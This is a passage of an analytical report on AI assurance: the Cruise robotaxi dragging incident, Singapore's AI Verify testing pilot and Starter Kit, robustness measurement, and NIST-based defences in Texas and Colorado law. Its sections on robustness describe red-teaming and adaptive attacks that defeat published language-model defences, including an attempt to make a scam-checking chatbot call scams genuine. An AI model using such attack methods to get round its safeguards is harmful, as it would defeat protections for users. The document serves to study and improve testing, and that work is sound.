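At about 9:29 p.m., a Cruise car with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian crossing against the signal passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 35 km/h, throwing her in front of the Cruise car, and then fled.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the car's data, measuring time from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian:

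| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, with the car about 6.5 metres short of the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
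| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact, and calculated that the car could have done so only by starting to brake the instant the pedestrian landed. Koopman replies that there were earlier warnings. The car had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan and predicted that their paths could cross, but its software did not account for a collision between two other road users. The car had also kept accelerating while the pedestrian was crossing its lane.

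The second movement is easier to judge, because Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Why the fall-back went wrong

Exponent traces the car's second movement to a mistake about where it had hit the pedestrian. The collision software used an object's tracked position just before an impact to work out where the impact occurred. The pedestrian was so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one. For this kind of side impact, Cruise had programmed a stop in the outermost lane, a milder response than the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

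That mistake alone should not have moved the car, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the map marked the edge of that lane incorrectly, so the software treated the car's position as unacceptable and searched for a better one.

For collisions, Cruise's software treated everything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable person, so the car did not need to recognise the object as a pedestrian. It moved off even though its software was already treating the thing it had hit as a person. Koopman calls this a poor approach to whole-system safety, which seems right. He suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to favour clearing the road.

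Remote staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the pull-over had already begun. If the car had waited, they could have kept it still. The fall-back for mechanical faults ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body impeded a wheel, the software detected that the wheels were turning unevenly, and the car stopped without recognising that anyone was there. Without that fall-back, the car might have gone on for up to 30 metres.

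Cruise paid the consultants who produced these findings, and it blacked out much of the technical report, including most of the detailed analysis of the car's response after the collision. In a comment, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) adds that Quinn Emanuel worked for both Cruise and GM and reported nothing about GM's internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Even so, the account of the fall-back is more credible because it damages Cruise.

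### Whether an assessment or a test could have shown the fault

A self-assessment would almost certainly not have revealed the problem. Cruise's 2022 safety report was fairly detailed about fall-backs, and a careful reader could have learned that its cars would pull over. But the five degraded states concern malfunctions, and Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Instead, the design was inadequate for the situation. ISO 21448, the standard that SMIRK's developers would have used, covers hazards of this type.

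A well-chosen test could have revealed the fault. If engineers had driven a car with a correct map into a dummy lying low in the outermost lane, the software might, on Exponent's account, have recorded a side impact, but the car would have stayed where it was and passed. With a wrong map and a correctly located impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and also passed. The fault appears when the map and the impact location are both wrong, or when the car starts in an inner lane and has to cross to the outer one. Engineers who varied both the lane and the position of the dummy would have had a fair chance of finding it. They could also have checked directly whether the software recorded a frontal impact.

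More driving on public roads was a poor way to look for such a fault. Cruise described the crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles (eight million kilometres). NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency's summary closing its investigation, lists five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them with injuries, so the two figures may cover different periods or vehicles. On either count, a fault that appears only when a pedestrian is in an unusual position may stay hidden for years.

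Cruise later told NHTSA that with updated software the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Before the crash, it could have checked whether the old software would keep the car stationary in such a scenario. Koopman reports that some Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through this kind of impact an "insane hypothetical".

### What binding law did

Breaking the 2017 guidance carried no penalty, but companies still had to obey the law. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash. It accused the company of failing to disclose, at a meeting on 3 October, that the car had dragged the pedestrian while pulling over. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the time of that meeting. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had tried to show officials the full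 video, that a bad internet connection had probably disrupted playback in three meetings, and that Cruise had been wrong to let the video "speak for itself".

In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because it tended to make the car pull over when it should stay put. This was the legal step that dealt with the fall-back itself. US law lets NHTSA act against safety defects in any vehicle, so the agency did not have to show that Cruise had departed from the guidance.

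In June 2021, NHTSA also issued a binding order requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. By 15 May 2022, it had received reports of 130 such crashes. Before the order, it had relied on the press, complaints from owners, companies that chose to contact it and a patchy early-warning system. Two crash reports under the order, together with public reports of cars encroaching on pedestrians, led it to investigate Cruise.

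The order depended on complete reports, and Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports both left out the dragging. A paralegal with little oversight drafted them, though Koopman notes that a deputy general counsel and the communications director had approved a narrative that omitted it. Cruise included the dragging in its 30-day report, after the suspension. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report and $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which licenses paid rides.

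Those sums were small compared with the other consequences. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff. Cruise had ceased operating by January 2025. Koopman argues that the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash, forced Cruise to shut down its service. If he is right, a company with the same dangerous fall-back might have kept its permit by being open with regulators.

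### Approval before sale

All these measures came after someone was hurt. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own new vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves the vehicles before sale. Those standards were written with human drivers in mind. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), NHTSA acknowledged that its regulatory notices had focused more on vehicle design than on how well the automated system drives.

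The European Union uses type approval, under which a national authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. Many of the technical rules come from UN regulations under a 1958 agreement that the United States has not joined. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways with a driver on board. If the driver does not respond within ten seconds of a request to take over, the system must begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre" and bring the car to a stop. The EU adopted its own rules for fully driverless vehicles in 2022. The manufacturer submits safety evidence, the authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and tests the vehicle, and the manufacturer reports on the vehicle's safety once it is in use. As adopted, the rules allowed at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The AI Act leaves most requirements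 for AI in such vehicles to this separate body of law.

Type approval might not have caught Cruise's fault, because an authority can run only so many tests and could have chosen ones the car would pass. But it would have given an outsider the power to ask how the car behaves after hitting someone, and to withhold approval until the manufacturer had a good answer.

UN negotiators set June 2026 as the target for adopting a broader regulation that would cover vehicles without a driver. Under the 1958 agreement, governments have six months to object to a new regulation, so even on that timetable it could not bind any country before the end of 2026.

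The US House of Representatives passed a bill on driverless cars in 2017, but the Senate never did, and much of the recent activity has come from the executive branch. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. These would begin to fill the gap that NHTSA acknowledged in 2020. The administration is also removing older requirements. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a proposal to allow highly automated cars without a brake pedal.

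Until such changes take effect, the existing standards apply. Techdirt reported in September 2026 that NHTSA was investigating whether Tesla's Cybercab complied with them, and that Amazon's Zoox had obtained an exemption for its robotaxi. The agency can therefore enforce rules on a car's equipment, but its guidance on safe stops remains optional.

### Whether the guidance should have been binding

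NHTSA argued that guidance should be voluntary because the technology was developing too quickly for anyone to know the right rules. It urged states not to write the guidance into law, because conflicting requirements could delay cars that might prevent many deaths. The Cruise crash gives some support to the argument that it was too early to set rules. In the 2017 text, NHTSA preferred that cars stop outside active lanes. If it had made this compulsory, it might have pushed every developer towards the manoeuvre that dragged the pedestrian. The case for staying still and waiting for remote help became much clearer after the crash.

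But a law could require a developer to show a regulator how it tested the fall-back, including after collisions, without prescribing the manoeuvre or the engineering. The crash-reporting order already works this way, and NHTSA introduced it while the technology was still changing. The burden need not be prohibitive either. 26 companies have published assessments that NHTSA expects to take 600 hours each, although real test evidence would take more work.

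An assessor can test the fall-back by putting a dummy under the car and seeing whether the car moves, without having to predict how someone would end up there. This answers a harder objection, that an outside assessor might have been no more imaginative than Cruise's engineers, since few people would have thought of one car throwing a pedestrian in front of another.

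## Singapore's AI Verify and the testing of robustness

AI Verify is a voluntary framework, with accompanying software, for companies to assess their AI systems. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Personal Data Protection Commission launched it in May 2022. IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, now publishes it. The first version covered traditional AI, such as models that score loan applications, and a revision in May 2025 added generative AI, such as chatbots.

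The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and benefit to society and the environment. Each principle comes with desired outcomes, processes for reaching them, and the evidence a company should keep. The company answers "Yes", "No" or "N/A" for each process and can add an explanation. The online version lists 106 of these checks, ten of them on robustness.

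Most checks call for documents, such as a plan for responding to security incidents, but a few call for test results. For traditional AI, the toolkit includes technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023). For generative AI, a separate tool called Project Moonshot runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a marking scheme, and supports red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail.

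At the end, the company can generate a summary report comparing its practices with the framework. The Singapore government's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, describes the toolkit as a means of "convenient self-assessment" and says its reports are for developers, managers and business partners. Outside auditors can use the same checklist, but if the company does not hire one, the report contains only the company's own assessment.

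### Risk and fall-back plans

AI Verify covers risk in more detail than ALTAI. A company has to assess the level of risk, taking into account the probability and severity of harm, the complexity of the model and the extent of human involvement. It should also have a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable. But the safety checks do not specify how much testing a given level of risk requires.

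Several checks concern fall-back plans. A low confidence score can trigger the plan, as can a "data outlier score", which flags inputs unlike the training data. The system should then switch to a backup server or to "sensible default behaviour", which the company has to define. Unlike ALTAI's low-confidence procedure, the outlier score can catch some mistakes the model makes with high confidence. Under a robustness check, the system can also alert administrators when it crosses a set limit and pause if that is safe. Staff should then re-examine any decisions it made in the meantime. Re-examination suits a loan model, since a bank can reverse a wrongful refusal.

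The framework lists "internal documentation of physical testing" as evidence that the system can switch to a backup. It does not specify how many trials the company should run or how many must succeed. One recommended backup is a second server kept ready to take over, which has the same weakness as ALTAI's duplicate system if both servers run the same model.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began a pilot to find out how outside testing of generative AI works in practice. They brought together 17 organisations that used or sold generative AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms. Under the rules in the Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), testers had to examine a whole application and not just the model inside it, the application had to be live or intended to go live, and the tester could not be the firm that built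 or deployed it. Two applications had more than one tester, and one testing firm only gave advice.

The applications included Changi Airport's chatbot, a bank's tool for drafting emails to wealthy clients, and a system at Changi General Hospital that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up examinations. At the hospital, the specialist tester, Softserve, added two tests to the obvious one of comparing the system's final summary and recommendation with a doctor's. It checked whether the system had extracted the right facts from the reports, and it used ordinary code to run those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines and see which recommendation should follow. If the final answer is wrong, these tests help to show whether the system misread the report or misapplied the guidelines. An overall quality score can also hide a serious error, since a colonoscopy summary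 can be accurate in every respect except the number of polyps and still be useless.

Finding or creating suitable test data was a problem in 13 of the 17 cases. Hospital records needed new annotation before automated testing, and some testers couldn't access data or even the application because of confidentiality. In three cases testers struggled to get repeatable results because the same application gave different answers to the same input. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. Most used only a few hundred test cases, although two testers ran tens or hundreds of thousands.

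Marking the answers was also difficult because a free-text summary has no single correct wording. Testers used a language model as a judge in 14 cases and human reviewers in 13, often to check the model's marking.

IMDA and the Foundation did not ask for the test results, which probably made it easier to recruit companies. The pilot is therefore evidence about how firms test, but not about how well the 17 applications performed.

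### What changed in the guidance

Alongside the pilot's findings, IMDA published draft testing guidelines on four risks: made-up or inaccurate answers, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. More than 60 companies commented. The final version, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), appeared in January and added bias in decision-making to the risks covered. It also includes tests of an application's components, much like those at the hospital, and uses several of the pilot's cases as examples.

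The Starter Kit is voluntary, but it is clearer than the AI Verify checklist about how much to test. IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one, with more edge cases where the risk is higher. These samples are small, so 30 prompts without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%, by the calculation used earlier for SMIRK's handover. With 200 prompts, the limit falls to about 1.5%.

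For rare failures, the Starter Kit repeats a figure from a guest article in the pilot report, that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. This is too low. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 independent prompts is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts. The error strengthens the point that both documents were making, which is that nobody can find rare failures just by asking more questions at random. Testers have to look for them where they are likely to occur.

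The pilot continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which has been running since July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). On 14 October 2026 IMDA released a second starter kit, for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using other software. Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026) reports that the kit followed cases of agents acting in unintended ways and covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes. IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms on the same day, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

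### How testers measure robustness

The simplest measure compares accuracy on clean and corrupted inputs. Under AI Verify, a company testing traditional AI calculates the share of correct predictions, adds noise to the data and calculates the share again. For generative AI, testers can add typing errors, swap words for synonyms or change the punctuation, and then apply the same marking scheme. In the pilot, the firm Resaro altered 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant by introducing missing values, numerical errors and logical errors. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes how the firm also put normal and altered questions to a search assistant at Singapore Airlines.

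A harder test uses inputs unlike the training data, such as scans from a hospital with different equipment. Sometimes the system should decline to answer. A shop's chatbot, for example, should answer questions about television refunds but not about whether parents are responsible for their children's crimes. Testers therefore count how often the chatbot goes off topic. They also have to count how often it refuses questions it should answer, as they did at Changi Airport, because a chatbot that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

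Under deliberate attack, an average can be badly misleading. Suppose testers take 100 scans and make ten slightly altered copies of each, and the system misreads exactly one copy of every scan. Its average accuracy on the copies is 90%. An attacker who can choose which copy to submit will defeat it every time. The relevant measure for attacks is worst-case accuracy, which counts an input as correct only if the system gets every permitted alteration of it right:

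worst-case accuracy = inputs with no successful alteration / all inputs

Here it is zero. Testers cannot try every alteration, so they report accuracy against the strongest attacks they found, and the true worst-case accuracy may be lower.

The pilot used the term more loosely for the bank's email tool, measuring robustness by how similar the drafts were when the tool received the same input twice. A tool that made the same mistake every time would score perfectly. The Starter Kit uses "robustness" for dependable behaviour when inputs vary and "consistency" for stable results when the test is repeated.

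### A score of 95% that falls to 70%

A hypothetical system classifies 95% of clean inputs correctly but only 70% under attack, so its errors per 1,000 inputs rise from 50 to 300. A second system also scores 95% on clean inputs but 94% under attack. The table applies four possible rules to both.

| Rule | 95% clean, 70% under attack | 95% clean, 94% under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Measure accuracy with and without attacks | Pass | Pass |
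| At least 90% overall, when 1% of inputs are attacks | Pass (94.75%) | Pass (94.99%) |
| At least 80% under attack | Fail | Pass |
| Lose no more than 10 points under attack | Fail | Pass |

AI Verify's robustness check requires only that a company run the test and record the result. The company can truthfully answer "Yes" however far its system's score fell, even if it fell by 25 points. A minimum score averaged over ordinary use and attacks does set a threshold, but attacks are so rare that they barely affect the average. A limit on the drop in score under attack would pass a poor system that scores 60% on clean inputs and 55% under attack, so it works only alongside a minimum score.

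The number of inputs tested also matters. If the 70% comes from 200 attacked inputs, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, which is too wide to tell whether the system meets a 75% threshold. With 1,000 inputs, the margin is about 3 points.

IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because an invented fact could do far more harm in a medical chatbot than in a poem. The objection is fair, and even the EU AI Act, which makes robustness a legal duty for high-risk systems, leaves others to set the number. The Starter Kit recommends that each company set its own thresholds before testing, so that it cannot change them to suit the results. For the most serious content, such as material that breaks the law, the kit recommends zero failures on the benchmark.

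For other risks, a company may relax its threshold after seeing the results if it documents the evidence for doing so. Suppose the company in the example had set a threshold of 80%, measured 70%, and then lowered the threshold to 65% because an employee reviews every output. The change might be justified if the employee catches most of the errors, but it might also be an excuse, and the Starter Kit does not require anyone outside the company to look at the evidence. If companies had to publish both the original and revised thresholds, each could still choose its own number, but customers could at least ask about the change.

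Singapore's government tests its own chatbots with Litmus, a service that uses 1,600 prompts. The default target is for 95% of responses to be safe, which allows 80 unsafe responses on the full set, though agencies can adjust the figure. IMDA adds that even one failure on a high-stakes matter, such as advice that could mislead citizens, should be investigated whatever the overall score. This second rule is important because one dangerous response is more serious than 80 mildly embarrassing ones.

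### Why fixed tests overstate robustness

A benchmark contains only the attacks its writers knew about, so a developer can fix the system's response to each one and still leave it open to a slightly different attack. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* makes the related point that a model may rank highly on a leaderboard and still fail once a company connects it to its own data and adds filters.

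In one small example from the pilot, the firm Advai tested CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that helps WhatsApp users identify scams. An attacker might want CheckMate to call a scam genuine. Advai began with about 400 prompts from two public collections, among other material, and then had people write 386 more specifically for CheckMate. IMDA reports that the tailored prompts were essential to finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate, but it gives no failure rates for the two sets.

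*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, examined 12 published defences for language models, most of which had let through almost no attacks in their developers' own tests. The team adapted its attacks to each defence instead of reusing a fixed set, and these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The results differed because the earlier tests did not adapt their attacks to the defences, whereas a real attacker would adapt.

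Litmus's developers defend the 95% threshold partly by arguing that most people who use a government chatbot mean no harm. That argument is reasonable for protecting ordinary users from bad answers, but much weaker where a single success is enough, for example in extracting confidential data. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts by the same person are not independent, but an attacker who learns from each failure will tend to do better than this.

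A drawback of adaptive testing is that the result depends on the attacker. A system may pass because it is robust, or because the tester was inexperienced or ran out of time. To make results comparable, a standard would have to specify the tester's access to the system, the number of attempts and the time allowed. Fixed tests remain useful for checking that an update has not made a system worse. Failing one is informative, but passing is weak evidence of safety against a capable attacker.

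The Starter Kit recommends red teaming alongside benchmarks. At Changi Airport, the testing firm PRISM Eval tested a chatbot with a tool that revised its prompts in response to the chatbot's replies. However, a company that follows only AI Verify's robustness check can meet it with a fixed set of noisy inputs.

### When several institutes test the same model

Government AI safety institutes have run joint exercises in which several teams test the same models, partly to find out how much the results depend on who does the testing. The institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the first in November 2024, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In a larger exercise led by Singapore, teams tested two models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*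 (2026) reports that the strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the language model that marked the answers, measured against human reviewers, varied in the same way.

An unreliable judge can do more than blur the results, as an invented example shows. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 10% of prompts in English and 15% in Telugu. The judge catches 80% of the unsafe answers in English but only 50% in Telugu, and in both languages it wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The measured rates are:

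- English: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%
- Telugu: 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 11.75%

The chatbot appears slightly safer in Telugu, but it is actually 50% more likely to give an unsafe answer. To detect this, testers need Telugu speakers to mark a sample of the answers by hand. Translating the prompts is also not enough, because people in different places have different ideas of what is offensive. In late 2024 IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence recruited experts from nine Asian countries to probe models in their own languages. They found that cultural bias was fairly common even in everyday use, when no one was trying to provoke it.

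A later joint exercise in 2025 covered AI agents and focused more on testing methods than on the models' scores. Test settings greatly affect agents' results. If an agent completes a task in 20% of attempts, a team that allows one attempt will record a 20% success rate, while a team that allows five and counts any success will record about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the percentages would think the teams had tested different agents.

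### Whether two testers would reach the same verdict

Participants in the Singapore pilot wanted standards that would ensure "same system, two testers = same outcome", as the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* puts it. The pilot was not set up to measure this. Most applications had only one tester. Changi Airport had two, but they ran different tests on its chatbot. PRISM Eval attacked it, while Guardrails AI simulated ordinary and unusual customers. The joint exercises come closer to measuring whether testers agree, but their participants were studying models and methods, and did not judge whether a product met a standard.

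Testers could easily disagree over how to define a basic term. They often measure whether a summary is "faithful" to its source, but the pilot's report warns that this can mean either that the source supports each claim or merely that it does not contradict any. If a summary makes 20 claims, of which the source supports 17, contradicts one and does not mention two, it scores 85% under the stricter definition and 95% under the looser one. With a pass mark of 90%, two testers who agree on how every claim relates to the source would reach opposite verdicts if they used different definitions.

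A study could separate the causes of disagreement by giving testers more freedom at each stage. Several firms would first mark the same set of answers, which isolates the effect of the grader. They would next run the same prompts themselves, which adds the effects of settings and chance. Finally, each firm would choose its own tests for the same application, as testers did in the pilot. Measuring Cohen's kappa at each stage would show where agreement falls. If it fell sharply only at the last stage, the standard would need to specify the tests more closely. If it was already low at the first, better definitions and marking guides would have to come first. Singapore's new accreditation scheme could require firms to take part in such comparisons, which would test more than each firm's individual competence.

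## The NIST risk framework as a defence in US state law

The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide that NIST, the US standards institute, published in 2023. Both it and AI Verify let each company set its own thresholds, but only the NIST framework has influenced state law. Texas offers a defence to some companies that follow this kind of framework. Colorado passed a law with a similar defence in 2024 but replaced it before any company could use the defence.

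The framework has four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets its policies on risk and decides who is responsible for what. Under "map", it works out what a system is for, whom it could harm and the limits of its knowledge. "Measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers decisions about which risks to treat and how to respond to failures. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the four functions into 72 outcomes, which it calls subcategories. An organisation may select the outcomes that suit its needs and resources, rather than treating them as a checklist. One outcome calls for regular assessments by independent assessors, internal experts who did not build the system, or both, so a company can meet it with its own staff. NIST does not certify anyone under the framework, whereas independent bodies do certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard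 for managing AI.

Risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. According to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Organisations should follow any limits that the law or their industry has set, and otherwise define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. The one firm limit NIST sets is that an organisation should safely stop development and deployment if severe harm is already happening, significant harm is imminent or a catastrophic risk is present, and not resume until it can manage the risk.

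### What the framework requires when a system fails

The main safety outcome, Measure 2.6, requires a company to demonstrate that a system is safe, that its remaining risk is within the company's tolerance, and that it "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". For example, a system that reads medical scans and was trained only on adults is beyond its limits when a hospital gives it a child's scan. Under Map 2.2, the company should already have documented those limits, which testers need to know to choose which inputs to try.

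Under Manage 2.4, the company should have the means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and the people responsible should know that it is their job. Manage 2.3 adds procedures for responding to unforeseen risks.

Govern 6.2 extends the planning to suppliers by calling for contingency processes for failures in third-party data or AI systems "deemed to be high-risk". The company decides which systems are high-risk, so if it rates a rented model as low-risk, it needs no contingency plan for that model under this outcome.

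The framework is stronger on who acts than on the other three parts of a fall-back plan. It also goes further than ALTAI on testing, because the company has to demonstrate safe failure and its safety metrics should reflect how quickly it responds to failures. But NIST gives no number for the trigger, does not specify how many trials a demonstration takes, and does not define "safely" in the outcome.

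### Two lenders with the same model

An invented example shows how much this leaves open. Two lenders rent the same model to decide loan applications, and each receives 10,000 applications a month. The vendor warns that the model is unreliable for people with irregular incomes, who make up 400 of each lender's applicants. The model wrongly refuses 20% of them.

Lender A decides to tolerate at most 30 wrongful refusals a month in this group. It installs a filter that recognises 90% of the irregular incomes and sends those applications to loan officers, who wrongly refuse 5%. Lender B tolerates 100 and lets the model decide every case. The expected wrongful refusals are:

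- Lender A: 360 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.20 = 26
- Lender B: 400 × 0.20 = 80

If the vendor's service fails, Lender A's officers take over the same day, but Lender B's applicants have to wait. Lender B's only other safeguard is a manager who audits a sample each month and disconnects the model if the estimate passes 100.

Both lenders have documented the model's limits, set a tolerance, measured the remaining risk and named someone who can turn the model off. Both can show that the risk is within their tolerance, although Lender B is three times as likely as Lender A to wrongly refuse an applicant with an irregular income. One could object that Lender B's system does not fail safely, because it treats cases beyond its limits like any others. Lender B could reply that refusing a loan is the safe state. Refusal protects the lender's money but harms the applicant, and Measure 2.6 does not specify whose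 safety counts.

### The Texas defence

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* prohibits certain uses of AI, such as building or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide. These rules took effect on 1 January 2026.

Following a NIST framework gives a company a defence only if it also discovered the violation in one of four ways listed in the Act: feedback from others, testing, following a state agency's guidelines, or an internal review. Only internal review depends on a framework. A company that relies on it must "substantially" comply with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk. The Profile is a companion to NIST's 2023 framework and covers systems that generate text, images and other content. An abridged copy in Open Casebook's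 *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* dates it to July 2024. A lender whose model only scores applications would more naturally rely on the 2023 framework, which also counts as a recognised framework.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so a person harmed by an AI system can file a complaint but cannot sue under it. The attorney general must first notify the company, which then has 60 days to cure the violation, document how it did so and change its policies to prevent a repeat. If it does all this, the attorney general may not sue. Otherwise the case can go to court, where a judge would have to decide whether the company substantially complied. The Act's chapters on duties and enforcement do not define substantial compliance or assign the burden of proving the defence, though courts normally place that burden on the party raising it. The court does presume that the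 company used reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise. Since companies can end many disputes by curing the violation, judges may get few chances to interpret the defence.

The defence also fits the Act rather awkwardly. NIST's framework is largely about preventing accidents, while most of the Act's prohibitions on private companies concern intentional wrongdoing. Evidence that a system disadvantages one group is not enough to prove intent to discriminate. A company is unlikely to discover through internal review something it meant to do, although head office might discover what one of its teams had done. Lender B did not intend its wrongful refusals, so it would probably not need the defence.

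A change in federal law could also limit enforcement. The Texas governor signed the bill on 22 June 2025 but instructed agencies to protect the state's federal funding if federal law later prohibited states from enforcing AI rules.

### Colorado's defence and its repeal

Colorado's law gave NIST's framework a larger role. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) required companies that use high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care against discrimination. Most also had to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. A company that met this requirement and its other duties under the law was presumed to have taken reasonable care.

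A company that had broken the law could still escape liability if it discovered the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, cured it, and otherwise complied with a recognised framework. For this defence, the law listed NIST's framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001, whereas its rule on risk programmes joined the two with "or". A company that followed only NIST's framework could therefore have met the rule on risk programmes and still lacked the defence, unless it also followed another qualifying framework.

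The company had to prove all this "to the attorney general", the same official who would be suing it. A court would presumably have had the last word, since the defence applied in a lawsuit, but the wording left this unclear.

No court had to resolve the question. The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. StateScoop reports that technology companies criticised its cost and its likely effect on innovation, and that Governor Jared Polis supported a delay. A later update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024) records that Polis signed a bill on 28 August 2025 moving the date to 30 June 2026.

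In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI was challenging Colorado's AI bias law in federal court. The Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked for a pause. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), a magistrate judge then barred penalties for any violation up to 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction.

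On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement for the 2024 law. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News that the earlier law "was pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to wider concern about over-regulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) calls the 2024 law "never implemented", so its NIST defence has no track record.

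The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and contains no defence based on NIST's or any other risk framework. The three laws compare as follows:

| | Texas, 2025 | Colorado, 2024 | Colorado, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework in the defence | NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework | NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or another that qualifies | None |
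| Discovery of the violation | By internal review, if relying on a framework | By feedback, adversarial testing or internal review | Not relevant |
| Cure | Not part of the defence, but curing within 60 days of notice prevents a lawsuit | Part of the defence | Within 60 days of notice, if the attorney general thinks a cure possible |
| Who proves the defence | Not stated | The company | Not relevant |
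| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Never implemented | In force from 1 January 2027 |

Colorado's new cure period expires in 2030, and the attorney general need not offer it to a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, says that the attorney general had promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber objected that such a statement does not bind future enforcement. To give businesses more certainty, it asked for at least twelve months after the final rules before the duties apply, or else a written enforcement policy with a procedure for curing violations.

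### Whether a framework without thresholds can show compliance

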